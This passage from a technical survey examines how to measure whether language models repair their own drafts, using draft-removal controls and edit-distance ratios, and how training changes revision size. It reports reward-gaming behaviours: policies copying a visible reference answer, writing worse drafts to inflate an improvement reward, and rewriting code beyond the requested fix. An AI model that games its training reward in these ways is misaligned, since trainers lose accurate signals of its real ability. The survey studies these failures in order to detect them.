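The simplest approximation to the causal test is to remove the draft and have the model answer from the problem alone. If it does just as well, its success with the draft is weak evidence of repair.

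Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, applied this control to hardware design. RTL (register-transfer level) code describes a circuit as registers and the logic that connects them. They collected 274 cases, from 112 design tasks, in which a model's code compiled but failed the task's tests. Six models then tried to write correct code from the broken code alone, the broken code with the specification, or the specification alone. The last column of the table is the success rate with the specification alone minus the rate with both inputs, so a positive number means the model did better without the broken code.

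| Model | Cases | Broken code only | Broken code and specification | Specification only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 260 | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.9% | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 271 | 34.3% | 71.6% | 69.0% | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 274 | 29.6% | 51.5% | 56.9% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 271 | 27.3% | 46.5% | 38.0% | −8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 274 | 19.0% | 39.1% | 41.2% | +2.2 |
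| Claude Opus 4.6 | 273 | 9.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% | +18.3 |

An ordinary repair benchmark would report only the column where models receive both the specification and the broken code. Readers would take Claude Opus 4.6's score of 51.6% in that column as a measure of its skill at fixing code, although it did far better with the specification alone. GPT-4.1, by contrast, seems to have gained something from seeing the broken code. All six models did better with the specification alone than with the broken code alone.

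The smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhu and Ranawat mostly drew one answer per case, and many cases come from the same design task, so they give no significance tests. In a separate set of 79 cases with GPT-5.5, excluding the first clock cycle of the simulation from scoring changed the apparent effect of adding the specification from −11.4 to +7.6 points. The table's scores also exclude that cycle.

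Even with a larger sample, similar averages could not show how a model produced any single output, which is why Zhu and Ranawat call the specification-only condition "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.5 might have rewritten most of the designs from the specification and repaired a few, or it might have repaired nearly all of them while being able to write most of them from scratch. The 57.3% it fixed with no specification suggests that it can repair designs, but not that it did so when it could rewrite them from the specification instead.

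In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) took 198 mathematics problems on which a small model had run out of space before answering, and asked it for the answer in a single line. When the prompt also listed candidate answers, adding the unfinished draft turned 39 wrong answers into right ones and 13 right answers into wrong ones. The average reflects only the net gain of 26, although the draft changed the result on 52 problems. If the two counts had been equal, the average would have shown no effect.

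Without the candidates, the draft raised accuracy from 9.1% to 33.8%, so here the model clearly used it. But the model had to answer without showing any working, so the only working was in the draft. This is evidence that a model can finish a calculation it has started, which is a different skill from finding an error.

### Dependence without repair

A model can depend heavily on its draft and still fail to repair it. Verma gave code models up to eight retries on failed programs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of all tasks when each retry started from the task alone, but 68.8% when it also saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong. Showing the model the actual test output instead of that notice also gave 68.8%. When models saw the failed program, between a third and two-thirds of retries, depending on the setup, were nearly identical to the previous attempt, which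 Verma calls anchoring. Seeing the failed program reduced the share of tasks solved by a similar amount for a 3-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same pattern appears when models answer multiple-choice questions. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models, now mostly old, to reconsider their answers to mathematics questions with four options. Four models' revised answers were no better than a fresh attempt, and the fifth's were slightly worse. Human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% under the same procedure. When told which answers were wrong, the two weakest models corrected only about 17% of them. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%.

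This is not true of every model or task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair matched or beat independent resampling for three of four models. A 70-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with repair, which used less than half the tokens. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did better with resampling.

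Removing the draft can also leave the reason for a success unclear, because something else in the prompt may have caused it. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) studied a model that wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one, but with short instructions chosen to match the failure, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. It recovered from 85.3% of failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for plain resampling. With instructions taken from a different kind of failure, it recovered from 86.1%. The instructions helped as advice about the task, but matching them to the error had no detectable benefit. When the model saw its failed program and had to edit it, it recovered from only 21.4% of failures, but the wording of the request also changed, so Aphale and Singh draw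 no conclusion about the cause.

When the reference is visible during correction training, removing the draft and measuring accuracy would be a poor way to distinguish repair from copying. A policy that always copies would succeed almost every time with or without the draft, and so would one that repairs when it has a draft and copies only when it has none. A trainer would learn more by altering the error in the draft and checking whether the correction changes with it.

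### When a correct rewrite is good enough

One can object that these distinctions don't matter if the answer is right. Someone who asks for a remainder wants the number 3 and doesn't care whether the policy repaired its first attempt.

The objection holds when the goal is accuracy on new problems and the policy wrote the rewrite itself. Starting again can even work better than correcting an answer. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) gave GPT-3.5 notes on similar past mistakes and compared two ways of using them on hard arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 64.0% when the model discarded an answer it judged wrong and solved the problem again, and 53.6% when it corrected the answer. Li and colleagues argue that a fresh start frees the model from its faulty reasoning, which fits Verma's results on anchoring. In code repair, *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports only a weak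 correlation between edit size and passing the tests. A trainer who cares only about right answers would lose good examples by rejecting every large revision.

A full rewrite fails as a repair when people have to read and maintain the result. A programmer who asks for a bug fix has to review every changed line, and a rewrite may alter behaviour that the tests do not cover. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, therefore argue that a useful repair should be minimal, easy to review and faithful to the original code. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also criticises the burden on reviewers.

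Teaching is another exception. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) recommends showing students a minimal patch, so they can concentrate on the faulty part, and guiding them towards the answer without revealing it. A full rewrite does neither, and it also doesn't help a trainer locate the error from the changed lines.

Even when only the answer counts, copying the reference is not justified, because the policy will have no reference at deployment. A trainer who cares only about accuracy therefore has good reason to reject full copies but no good reason to reject fresh solutions, although both can be at the same edit distance from the draft.

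## How edit distance measures the size of a revision

The standard version of edit distance, which the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes, counts each insertion, deletion or substitution of a symbol as 1. A fresh solution and a full copy of the reference answer can be equally far from the draft by this measure.

### Working out a distance by hand

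Let a be a draft of m symbols and b a revision of n symbols. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i symbols of a and the first j symbols of b. Reducing i symbols to nothing takes i deletions, and building j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] \end{cases}$$

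The first option deletes a symbol of the draft, the second inserts a symbol of the revision, and the third pairs the two symbols. The bracket is 0 if the paired symbols match and 1 if they differ. The distance between the whole texts is D(m, n).

In the remainder problem, the main numbers in the draft are 4, 6, 8, 192 and 1, and those in the repair are 4, 6, 1, 24 and 3. The table has the draft down the side and the repair along the top.

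| | (nothing) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 24 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 192 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the cell where the draft's 8 meets the repair's 1, deleting the 8 gives 1 + 1 = 2, inserting the 1 also gives 1 + 1 = 2, and substituting the 1 for the 8 gives 0 + 1 = 1. The cell holds the smallest of these, 1. The bottom right cell holds the distance, 3. The three edits change 8 to 1, 192 to 24, and 1 to 3.

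Another way to turn the draft into the repair is to delete the 8 and the 192, keep the draft's final 1 as the repair's third number, and insert the 24 and the 3, at a cost of 4. The two 1s match by accident, because the draft's 1 is the wrong remainder and the repair's 1 replaces the 8. At standard costs, the three substitutions have a lower total, 3. If a substitution cost 2, they would total 6, and the accidental match would have the lower total.

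### Characters, tokens, lines or steps

The symbols in the recurrence can be characters, tokens, lines or whole steps of reasoning, and the choice changes the result. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a study of models editing one another's code, gives the example of a model that needlessly renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. A character-level distance counts five deletions for each occurrence. A line-level distance counts one substitution for each line containing the variable, the same as if the model had rewritten the whole line.

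Counting changed lines suits programs because programmers review changes line by line, and *QiMeng-PRepair* measures edits this way. It works badly for written mathematics, where a whole solution may be one paragraph. If the draft is a single line, correcting one digit changes 100% of its lines.

Counting tokens is a reasonable compromise for mathematics, though two models may split the same text differently. Counting characters avoids that problem but gives long words more weight than short ones. To capture both the amount of text and the number of places changed, Zhong and colleagues also add 1 to the number of changed characters and to the number of changed lines, then multiply the results. A change of 100 characters scores 101 × 2 = 202 if it is all on one line and 101 × 11 = 1,111 if it is spread over ten.

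Reasoning steps are the unit closest to what a trainer cares about, but someone has to decide where each step ends and when two steps are the same. If steps must match exactly, any rewording counts as a new step. *Levenshtein module*, part of the documentation for the common Python library RapidFuzz, describes a function that compares two lists of strings and counts replacing a string with a similar one as a smaller edit. A trainer could use it to compare lists of steps.

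### The cost of long solutions

The table has one cell for each pair of symbols, so doubling the length of both texts quadruples the work. Comparing a 10,000-token draft with a 10,000-token revision takes 100 million cells. RapidFuzz first removes any beginning or ending that the texts share, then handles 64 cells at a time, so even if nothing is removed, the comparison takes about 1.6 million steps. It can also choose a faster method if the caller sets a maximum distance. A filter can use this option because it only has to check whether the distance exceeds its cut-off.

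*Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026) reviews faster algorithms. One takes time proportional to N + k², where N is the total length of the two texts and k is the distance between them. For two 10,000-token texts that differ by 200 edits, N + k² is 60,000. This method saves little on full rewrites, because if k is close to 10,000, k² is close to 100 million, the number of cells in the full table. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that approximates the distance as closely as desired in nearly linear time.

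Theorists doubt that any algorithm can compute edit distance exactly in much less than quadratic time in the worst case. Their original reason was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The quadratic limit also follows from the weaker Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which Gorbachev says has not been refuted, and Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives it from a newer conjecture. Quadratic time is still practical for filtering revisions, since a few million simple operations take very little compute compared with generating 10,000 tokens with a language model.

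### Three divisors

Four edits are a large change to a ten-token draft and a trivial one to a draft of a thousand tokens, so researchers usually divide the distance by a length. They don't all choose the same one:

- Kumar and colleagues divide by the total length of the draft and the revision.
- *QiMeng-PRepair* divides by the number of lines in the faulty program. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting*, do the same with tokens.
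- RapidFuzz divides by the largest distance possible for texts of those lengths. At standard costs, this is the length of the longer text.

The table gives the edit ratios for five revisions of a 40-token draft. Every column except the last uses a substitution cost of 1. "Unrelated" tokens match nothing in the draft.

| Revision | Distance | Divided by total length | Divided by draft length | Divided by longer text | Total length, substitution cost 2 |
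|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 4 tokens | 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Replaces all 40 with 40 unrelated tokens | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replaces all 40 with 120 unrelated tokens | 120 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replaces all 40 with 10 unrelated tokens | 40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps all 40 and adds 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Suppose a trainer divides edit distance by the combined length of the draft and the revision, and treats any ratio above 0.6 as a full rewrite. A revision that replaced every token of the draft with an unrelated one would pass the filter, because its ratio is 0.5. At standard costs, the distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so the ratio can exceed 0.6 only if one text is more than one and a half times as long as the other. For a 40-token draft, the filter misses any complete rewrite of 27 to 60 tokens.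 A policy that copies a reference of about the same length as its draft would never trigger the filter.

Dividing by the draft's length avoids this, but the result has no upper limit. Zhu and colleagues describe their ratio as the proportion of the source that has changed, which can't be right when the ratio is 3. Long additions also raise the ratio sharply. The revision in the last row keeps the whole draft and still gets 2.0, twice the value for replacing every token in the draft with a different one.

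Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text keeps the ratio between 0 and 1 and gives every complete rewrite a 1, whatever its length. This ratio is the easiest of the three to interpret for detecting full rewrites, although a revision that keeps the draft and adds a lot of text still scores fairly high.

Zhong and colleagues use another scale, on which the smallest edit by any of the models they compare on a task is 0 and the largest is 1. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that a model changed 30% of the code, and a cut-off chosen for an edit ratio can't be applied to these scores.

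### The substitution cost in SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues define SCoRe's ratio as the edit distance between the two responses divided by their total length. Whether a cut-off of 0.6 would work on this ratio depends on the substitution cost, but they don't specify the cost, the unit or the software.

The missing detail matters because software that divides by the combined length of the two strings often counts a substitution as two edits. RapidFuzz's `ratio` function, for example, allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a symbol takes one of each. The misspelling "lewenstein" is 2 edits from "levenshtein" if a substitution counts as one edit, and 3 if it counts as two. The words have 10 and 11 letters, so `ratio` returns a similarity of 1 − 3/21, or about 0.86.

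With a substitution cost of 2, the distance depends only on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of symbols that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. If its length is L, the ratio is

$$\frac{m + n - 2L}{m + n} = 1 - \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

This ratio is 1 when the texts share nothing, as in the last column of the table. If Kumar and colleagues used such a function, a ratio of 0.5 in their results means that about half of the text survived. If they used standard Levenshtein distance, the same ratio could mean that none of it survived. Anyone borrowing a cut-off from SCoRe's published distances would first have to find out which function was used.

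### Comparing an edit with a known fix

A large edit ratio may simply mean that the draft needed a lot of work. *QiMeng-PRepair* therefore also measures a model's edit against that of a known fix. Let X be the faulty program, Y the known fix and Y′ the model's output. The output counts as a success under the measure fix_p only if it passes every test and

$$\frac{D(X, Y')\,/\,|X|}{D(X, Y)\,/\,|X|} = \frac{D(X, Y')}{D(X, Y)} \leq p$$

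The number of lines in X cancels, so the choice of divisor makes no difference here. The paper lists as a limitation that changing 1 line in 3 gives the same edit ratio as changing 10 lines in 30, though the second takes longer to review. Similarly, fix_p is the same for two edits where one would do as for twenty where ten would do.

In one of the paper's examples, a function should round halves away from zero but rounds 14.5 down to 14. Swapping the rounding operations on two lines fixes it. If the known fix makes only this swap, a correct output may change at most two lines under fix₁, three under fix₁.₅ and four under fix₂. A model trained only for correctness rewrote the function in half as many lines, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

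The paper presents a repair as minimal, and it changes the two lines that need changing, but the printed version also removes a pair of redundant brackets from a third line. An exact comparison of lines would give three edits instead of two, so the repair would pass fix₁.₅ but fail fix₁ because of a change that has no effect on the program.

A problem may also have several good fixes of different sizes. In the remainder problem, redoing the division changes one number, while replacing the 8 with 1 before multiplying changes three. If the known fix is to redo the division, the other fix is three times as large and fails even fix₂.

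fix_p has a more basic weakness as a defence against copying, because an exact copy of the known fix has a ratio of 1 and passes at the strictest setting. If the reference is an independent solution that differs from the draft in 36 of 40 tokens, any correct revision with up to 36 edits also passes. The measure works well for over-editing, where the known fix is close to the faulty program and is not shown to the model.

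### Changes that edit distance misjudges

Edit distance compares symbols without regard to their meaning. Changing a remainder from 1 to 3 counts as one edit, and so does changing it from 3 to 1. A revision that ruins a correct draft can therefore have the same edit distance as one that repairs a wrong draft, so a trainer still needs an answer checker or tests to tell them apart.

Edit distance can be as large for a reordering as for a full rewrite. If a policy swaps the first and second halves of a 40-token draft in which no token appears twice, the distance is 40, the same as if it had replaced every token. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring symbols as a single edit, which helps with typing errors but not with moved paragraphs. RapidFuzz has a function that ignores the order of strings in a list. It would match steps that had moved, but it would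 also match an argument to a version with its steps in an impossible order.

Renaming variables has a similar effect. If a policy changes n to k throughout a solution, every occurrence counts as an edit, though the mathematics is the same. For programs, a trainer can rename variables consistently before comparing, much as Clara does when matching students' solutions.

Layout is the easiest of these to deal with. Zhong and colleagues run both versions of a program through the same formatter, then strip comments and blank lines before measuring. Standardising spacing and notation would do the same for mathematics. Stripping comments is a drawback if the trainer wants to know how much of a draft's explanation survived.

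### Overlap by chance

Two solutions to the same problem share text even if neither writer saw the other's work. Both solutions repeat names and numbers from the problem, use the same standard phrases and, if both are correct, reach the same answer. A complete rewrite therefore rarely reaches the maximum edit distance.

The prompt can add to the overlap between a draft and its revision. Kumar and colleagues told their model to end every mathematics solution with "Final Answer: The final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." These phrases add 11 fixed words. If a draft and a revision of 40 words each share only those words, the distance is at most 29, which is 0.73 of the draft's length and 0.36 of the total length. In their programming examples, the model copied out the function's description in both attempts, which made much of the text in a short program identical regardless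 of any changes to the code.

A trainer can reduce the overlap between independently written solutions by removing the parts that the prompt dictates. Measuring distance in words instead of letters also helps, because there are far fewer distinct letters than distinct words, so unrelated texts have many more letters in common by chance. To estimate the overlap that remains, the trainer can have the model solve the same problem several times from the problem alone and measure the distances between those solutions, which show how different two texts are when neither is a revision of the other.

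### Measuring the distance to the reference as well

The distance from the draft to the revision shows how much the policy changed, and a trainer who has the reference solution can also measure the distance from the revision to the reference. The table gives both distances for four revisions in the remainder problem, calculated from only the main numbers with standard edit weights. The draft is 4, 6, 8, 192, 1 and the reference is 4, −1, 1, −4, 3.

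| Revision | Main numbers | Distance to draft | Distance to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the 8 with 1 and works on from there | 4, 6, 1, 24, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Changes only the remainder | 4, 6, 8, 192, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fresh solution by expanding the product | 12, 44, 48, 38, 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Full copy | 4, −1, 1, −4, 3 | 4 | 0 |

The fresh solution is further from the draft than the copy is, so any cut-off on that distance that rejects the copy also rejects the fresh solution. Distance to the reference separates the two, since it is 4 for the fresh solution and 0 for the copy.

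The repair in the first row is closer to the reference than to its own draft, although the policy never used the reference. A small distance to the reference therefore does not by itself show copying. Correct solutions tend to share correct numbers, so a revision may move towards the reference simply because it is becoming correct. With only five numbers, a few matches change the distance a lot.

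It is better to compare a revision's distance from the reference with the distances of correct solutions that the model wrote without seeing the reference. Suppose that for a 40-token reference, these solutions are usually between 25 and 35 edits from it. A revision that is 38 edits from the draft and 31 from the reference looks like an independent rewrite. One that is 37 from the draft and 2 from the reference is very probably a copy, either from the prompt or from memory. But if the problem has one natural method and independent solutions are often within 5 edits of the reference, a distance of 2 is only weak evidence of copying.

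The measurement also needs a draft that differs from the reference. Levenshtein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which here means

$$D(\text{draft},\text{reference}) \leq D(\text{draft},\text{revision}) + D(\text{revision},\text{reference})$$

If the draft and the reference are 36 edits apart, a revision within 2 edits of the reference must be at least 34 edits from the draft, so no revision can be close to both. But if the draft follows the reference's method and goes wrong only in the last line, a repair of the draft and a copy of the reference are each close to both texts, so we can't use the two distances to distinguish them.

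The nearest published precedent is how Zhong and colleagues built their test data. They wanted models to write their own versions of developers' functions. When a version failed its tests, one agent read the developer's function and wrote a repair plan in plain language, and a second agent followed the plan without seeing that function. Zhong and colleagues then discarded any version that overlapped the developer's by more than 50%, in case the model had remembered the original or picked up its style. Their overlap score, from Python's `difflib` library, is not an edit distance, but it serves the same purpose as the distance to the reference. They don't measure how much independently written versions overlap, so it is unclear how many of those the limit removed.

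A policy can also copy the reference into a longer text. If a revision contains a 40-token reference word for word plus 80 other tokens, its distance to the reference is 80, or 0.67 when divided by the length of the revision. The longest common subsequence reveals the copy because it includes all 40 reference tokens, so its length divided by the reference's length is 1.0. Very long revisions can get a high ratio by chance, so this measure needs the same comparison with independent solutions.

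A paraphrased copy can still pass, since its wording may differ from the reference's as much as a fresh solution's would. A patched copy can also pass. The second row of the table would look the same if the policy had taken the 3 from the reference.

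## How training changes the size of revisions

To detect copying by edit distance, a trainer needs to know how much a policy changes its drafts when it has nothing to copy. Experiments show that training can raise or lower this amount. Some policies learned to return almost the same answer twice, and others learned to rewrite programs that needed only a small fix.

### Policies that stop revising

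Before developing SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues tried to teach self-correction by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write drafts and revisions for MATH problems and built two training sets from them. STaR keeps only the exchanges in which the model corrected a wrong draft. Pair-SFT matches a wrong answer with a correct one that need not be a revision of it. An extended version of each set adds pairs in which both answers are correct, to teach the model to leave correct drafts alone.

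The table gives the results, with SCoRe for comparison. The last column adds the two before it.

| Training | Draft accuracy | Revision accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 25.0% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
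| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 7.2% |

Where fine-tuning helped, it mostly did so by making the model spoil fewer correct answers. Pair-SFT barely increased the share of problems that the model fixed, but it cut the share that the model spoiled from 15.8% to 3.6%. After training on the extended set, the Pair-SFT model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The SCoRe model also changed the correctness of far fewer answers than the untrained model, but it fixed 14.5% of its wrong drafts, compared with about 10% before training.

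Kumar and colleagues measured edit ratios, which are the edit distance between the draft and the revision divided by their total length. The untrained model sometimes made very large edits, while the STaR and Pair-SFT models often made none. The Pair-SFT model edited somewhat more than the STaR model. The chart of these ratios includes SCoRe, but the text compares only the other models and gives no averages.

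Although the basic STaR model rarely made a large edit, it changed a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, more than the untrained model did.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the revision, the policy soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt. Without SCoRe's first stage, which reduces the coupling between the two attempts, the gain from revising was 2.2 points instead of 4.4. *PAG* (2025) reports a similar sharp fall in changed answers under ordinary two-attempt training. It prevented this by having the policy judge its draft and revise only if it judges the draft wrong.

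A policy can become less likely to revise when its training includes no revisions. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured how often models produced a new answer when a user kept telling them to try again. After reinforcement learning on single answers, the rate fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. These figures count only new answers, so they exclude revisions in which a policy rewrote its reasoning but reached the same answer.

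### A small model that hardly revised to begin with

Some models make tiny edits before any correction training. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. When the second program was wrong, the edit ratio between the first and second programs was 0.05 or less in 93% of Qwen's cases and 32% of Gemini's. A ratio that low means the two programs are nearly identical, whichever of the usual divisors is used.

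This starting point caused a problem when Cho and colleagues trained the Qwen model with SCoRe. If a model writes almost the same text both times, changing how it writes revisions also changes its drafts. The first stage rewards better revisions but penalizes changes to the drafts, so the reward and the penalty conflict. In their runs, the penalty grew very large and the reward fell to zero.

They tested this explanation by first fine-tuning the model on Qwen drafts paired with Gemini revisions, so that its two attempts would differ. SCoRe's first stage then no longer collapsed, even with a strong penalty. Removing the penalty also prevented the collapse.

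Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on drafts and rewards the exchange as a whole:

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + \gamma\, r_1$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the draft and the revision pass, and γ is 0.5. With γ at 0, only the improvement counts, and the policy often raised its reward by writing worse drafts. With γ at 1, the formula reduces to r₂, and the policy didn't learn to correct itself.

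With γ at 0.5, accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, rose from 45.0% on drafts to 54.2% on revisions. The trained policy fixed 11.0% of its programs and broke 1.8%, while the starting model had fixed 1.2% and broken none. A policy that barely revises can therefore learn to revise.

The example revisions vary in size. In one, the policy corrects a function's name but keeps its logic. In another, it moves a helper function, which sums a number's divisors, to the top of the program and rewrites the function that uses it. Edit distance would count the move as a large change.

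### Policies that learn to rewrite

*QiMeng-PRepair* reports the opposite trend. The researchers had a model insert bugs into correct programs and discarded any altered program that still passed its tests. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models to repair the rest. In the runs described here, a repair earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed, regardless of its size.

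As training went on, more repairs passed, but the edits also grew. The edit ratio (line edits divided by lines in the faulty program) rose above 0.6.

The table compares the models before and after this training on separate test problems in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A "tight fix", measured by fix₁, passes the tests with no more line edits than the known fix. The last column shows the share of passing fixes that are tight.

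| Model and language | Passes tests | Tight fix | Share of passing fixes that are tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78% → 80.52% | 33.72% → 34.27% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.28% → 89.82% | 60.67% → 47.44% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91% → 47.90% | 34.08% → 18.55% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36% → 68.37% | 36.70% → 8.49% | 64% → 12% |

All four models passed more tests after training, and a smaller share of each model's passing fixes were tight. The smaller Python model's rate of tight fixes hardly changed, but only because it produced many more passing fixes.

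After training, the larger Verilog model rarely made tight fixes. It had produced at least one tight fix in ten attempts on 54.3% of problems before training, but did so on only 10.2% afterwards.

Part of this fall comes from counting lines rather than tokens. When the researchers counted tokens, the share of the larger model's Verilog outputs that were tight fixes fell from 43.5% to 16.3%. The share fell only from 49.7% to 38.4% when they allowed up to twice as many token edits as in the known fix. Many of the extra changed lines must have contained only small changes. Comments and layout do not explain the growth in revision size, because the researchers removed both before measuring.

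A test of generation speed gives separate evidence that the trained models reused less of the draft. In the test, a program guessed the next few tokens of the output by looking for matching text in the prompt, and the model then accepted or rejected the guesses. Training for correctness reduced the share of guesses accepted from 49.8% to 26.0% on Verilog and from 57.7% to 47.9% on Python.

The tendency to rewrite also carried over to Verilog, where it did not help. After training on Python repairs, a model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its rate of tight fixes fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

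The reward did not depend on edit size, so large edits must have become more common for another reason. The most likely reason is that rewriting a function passed the tests more often than searching for the bug did. GRPO would then have reinforced rewriting, just as it would reinforce copying from a visible reference. Penalizing large edits in the reward reversed the trend.

Revisions can get larger on training problems without getting larger on new ones. In *PreciseCoder*, a model trained only to pass tests went from editing 3.94 lines per training problem to 8.28, but on held-out problems it edited 13.8 lines, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 15.3.

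### Rewriting by general-purpose models

Models that have not been specially trained in repair also over-edit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions and asked models to fix them. The functions averaged about ten lines, and changing a single token could repair half of them. They tested 50 settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two.

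They measured how far each passing repair went beyond the known fix. For a faulty program C, a model's repair M and the known fix G, the excess is

$$e(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where d is the token edit distance divided by the length of the longer program. The average excess was 0.195. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered it to 0.131, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

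The effect of the request depended on the model. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits, and its excess fell only from 0.070 to 0.056. In one example, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, handled missing values and resampled a curve, none of which the tests required.

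Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess from five models. In 64.2% of them, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63.2% it had solved the task again instead of patching the program; some repairs did both. A person inspected 100 high-excess repairs, reached a clear verdict on 96, and judged 17.7% of those 96 to be valid alternative fixes. A large excess is therefore not always a mistake, even when the program's known bug is small.

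The gain from one added clause suggests that many models can make local repairs but don't do so by default. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* supports this. Removing the instruction to make minimal edits lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's edit precision by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's to below 20%.

### Teaching a model to make small edits

Zhu and colleagues also compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make minimal repairs:

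- Supervised fine-tuning on the exact known fixes.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own passing repairs, using up to three with the smallest edits out of eight attempts.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour its smallest passing edit over its largest.
- Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 − e(M) for a passing repair and −0.2 for a failed one.

Under this last reward, a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. The table shows how the trained models did on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

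| Training | Passes, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Passes, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fixes | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the known fixes seems to have learned to undo particular kinds of bug. Its edits were consistently tiny, but more than half of its repairs failed on new kinds of bug. Its negative excess means its successful repairs were, on average, slightly smaller than the known fixes. The other three methods passed about equally often on new bugs, and reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits of the three without reducing general programming ability.

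This advantage depended on the reward. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness gave an excess of 0.189 and a pass rate of 73.5%. The untrained model had an excess of 0.089 in a related test with one bug per program. This suggests that training for correctness enlarged the edits, as in *QiMeng-PRepair*, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different programs and numbers of bugs.

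The preference for small edits carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.114 to 0.060. The model fixed only about 7% of these bugs both before and after training.

### What might decide the direction

No study has varied the possible causes one at a time, but the experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. The most important difference may be whether an unchanged draft can earn a reward. Before training, Kumar and colleagues' model was right more often on its drafts than on its revisions on MATH, so repeating a draft would earn more reward on average than revising it. Training therefore favours repetition until the model becomes better at revising.

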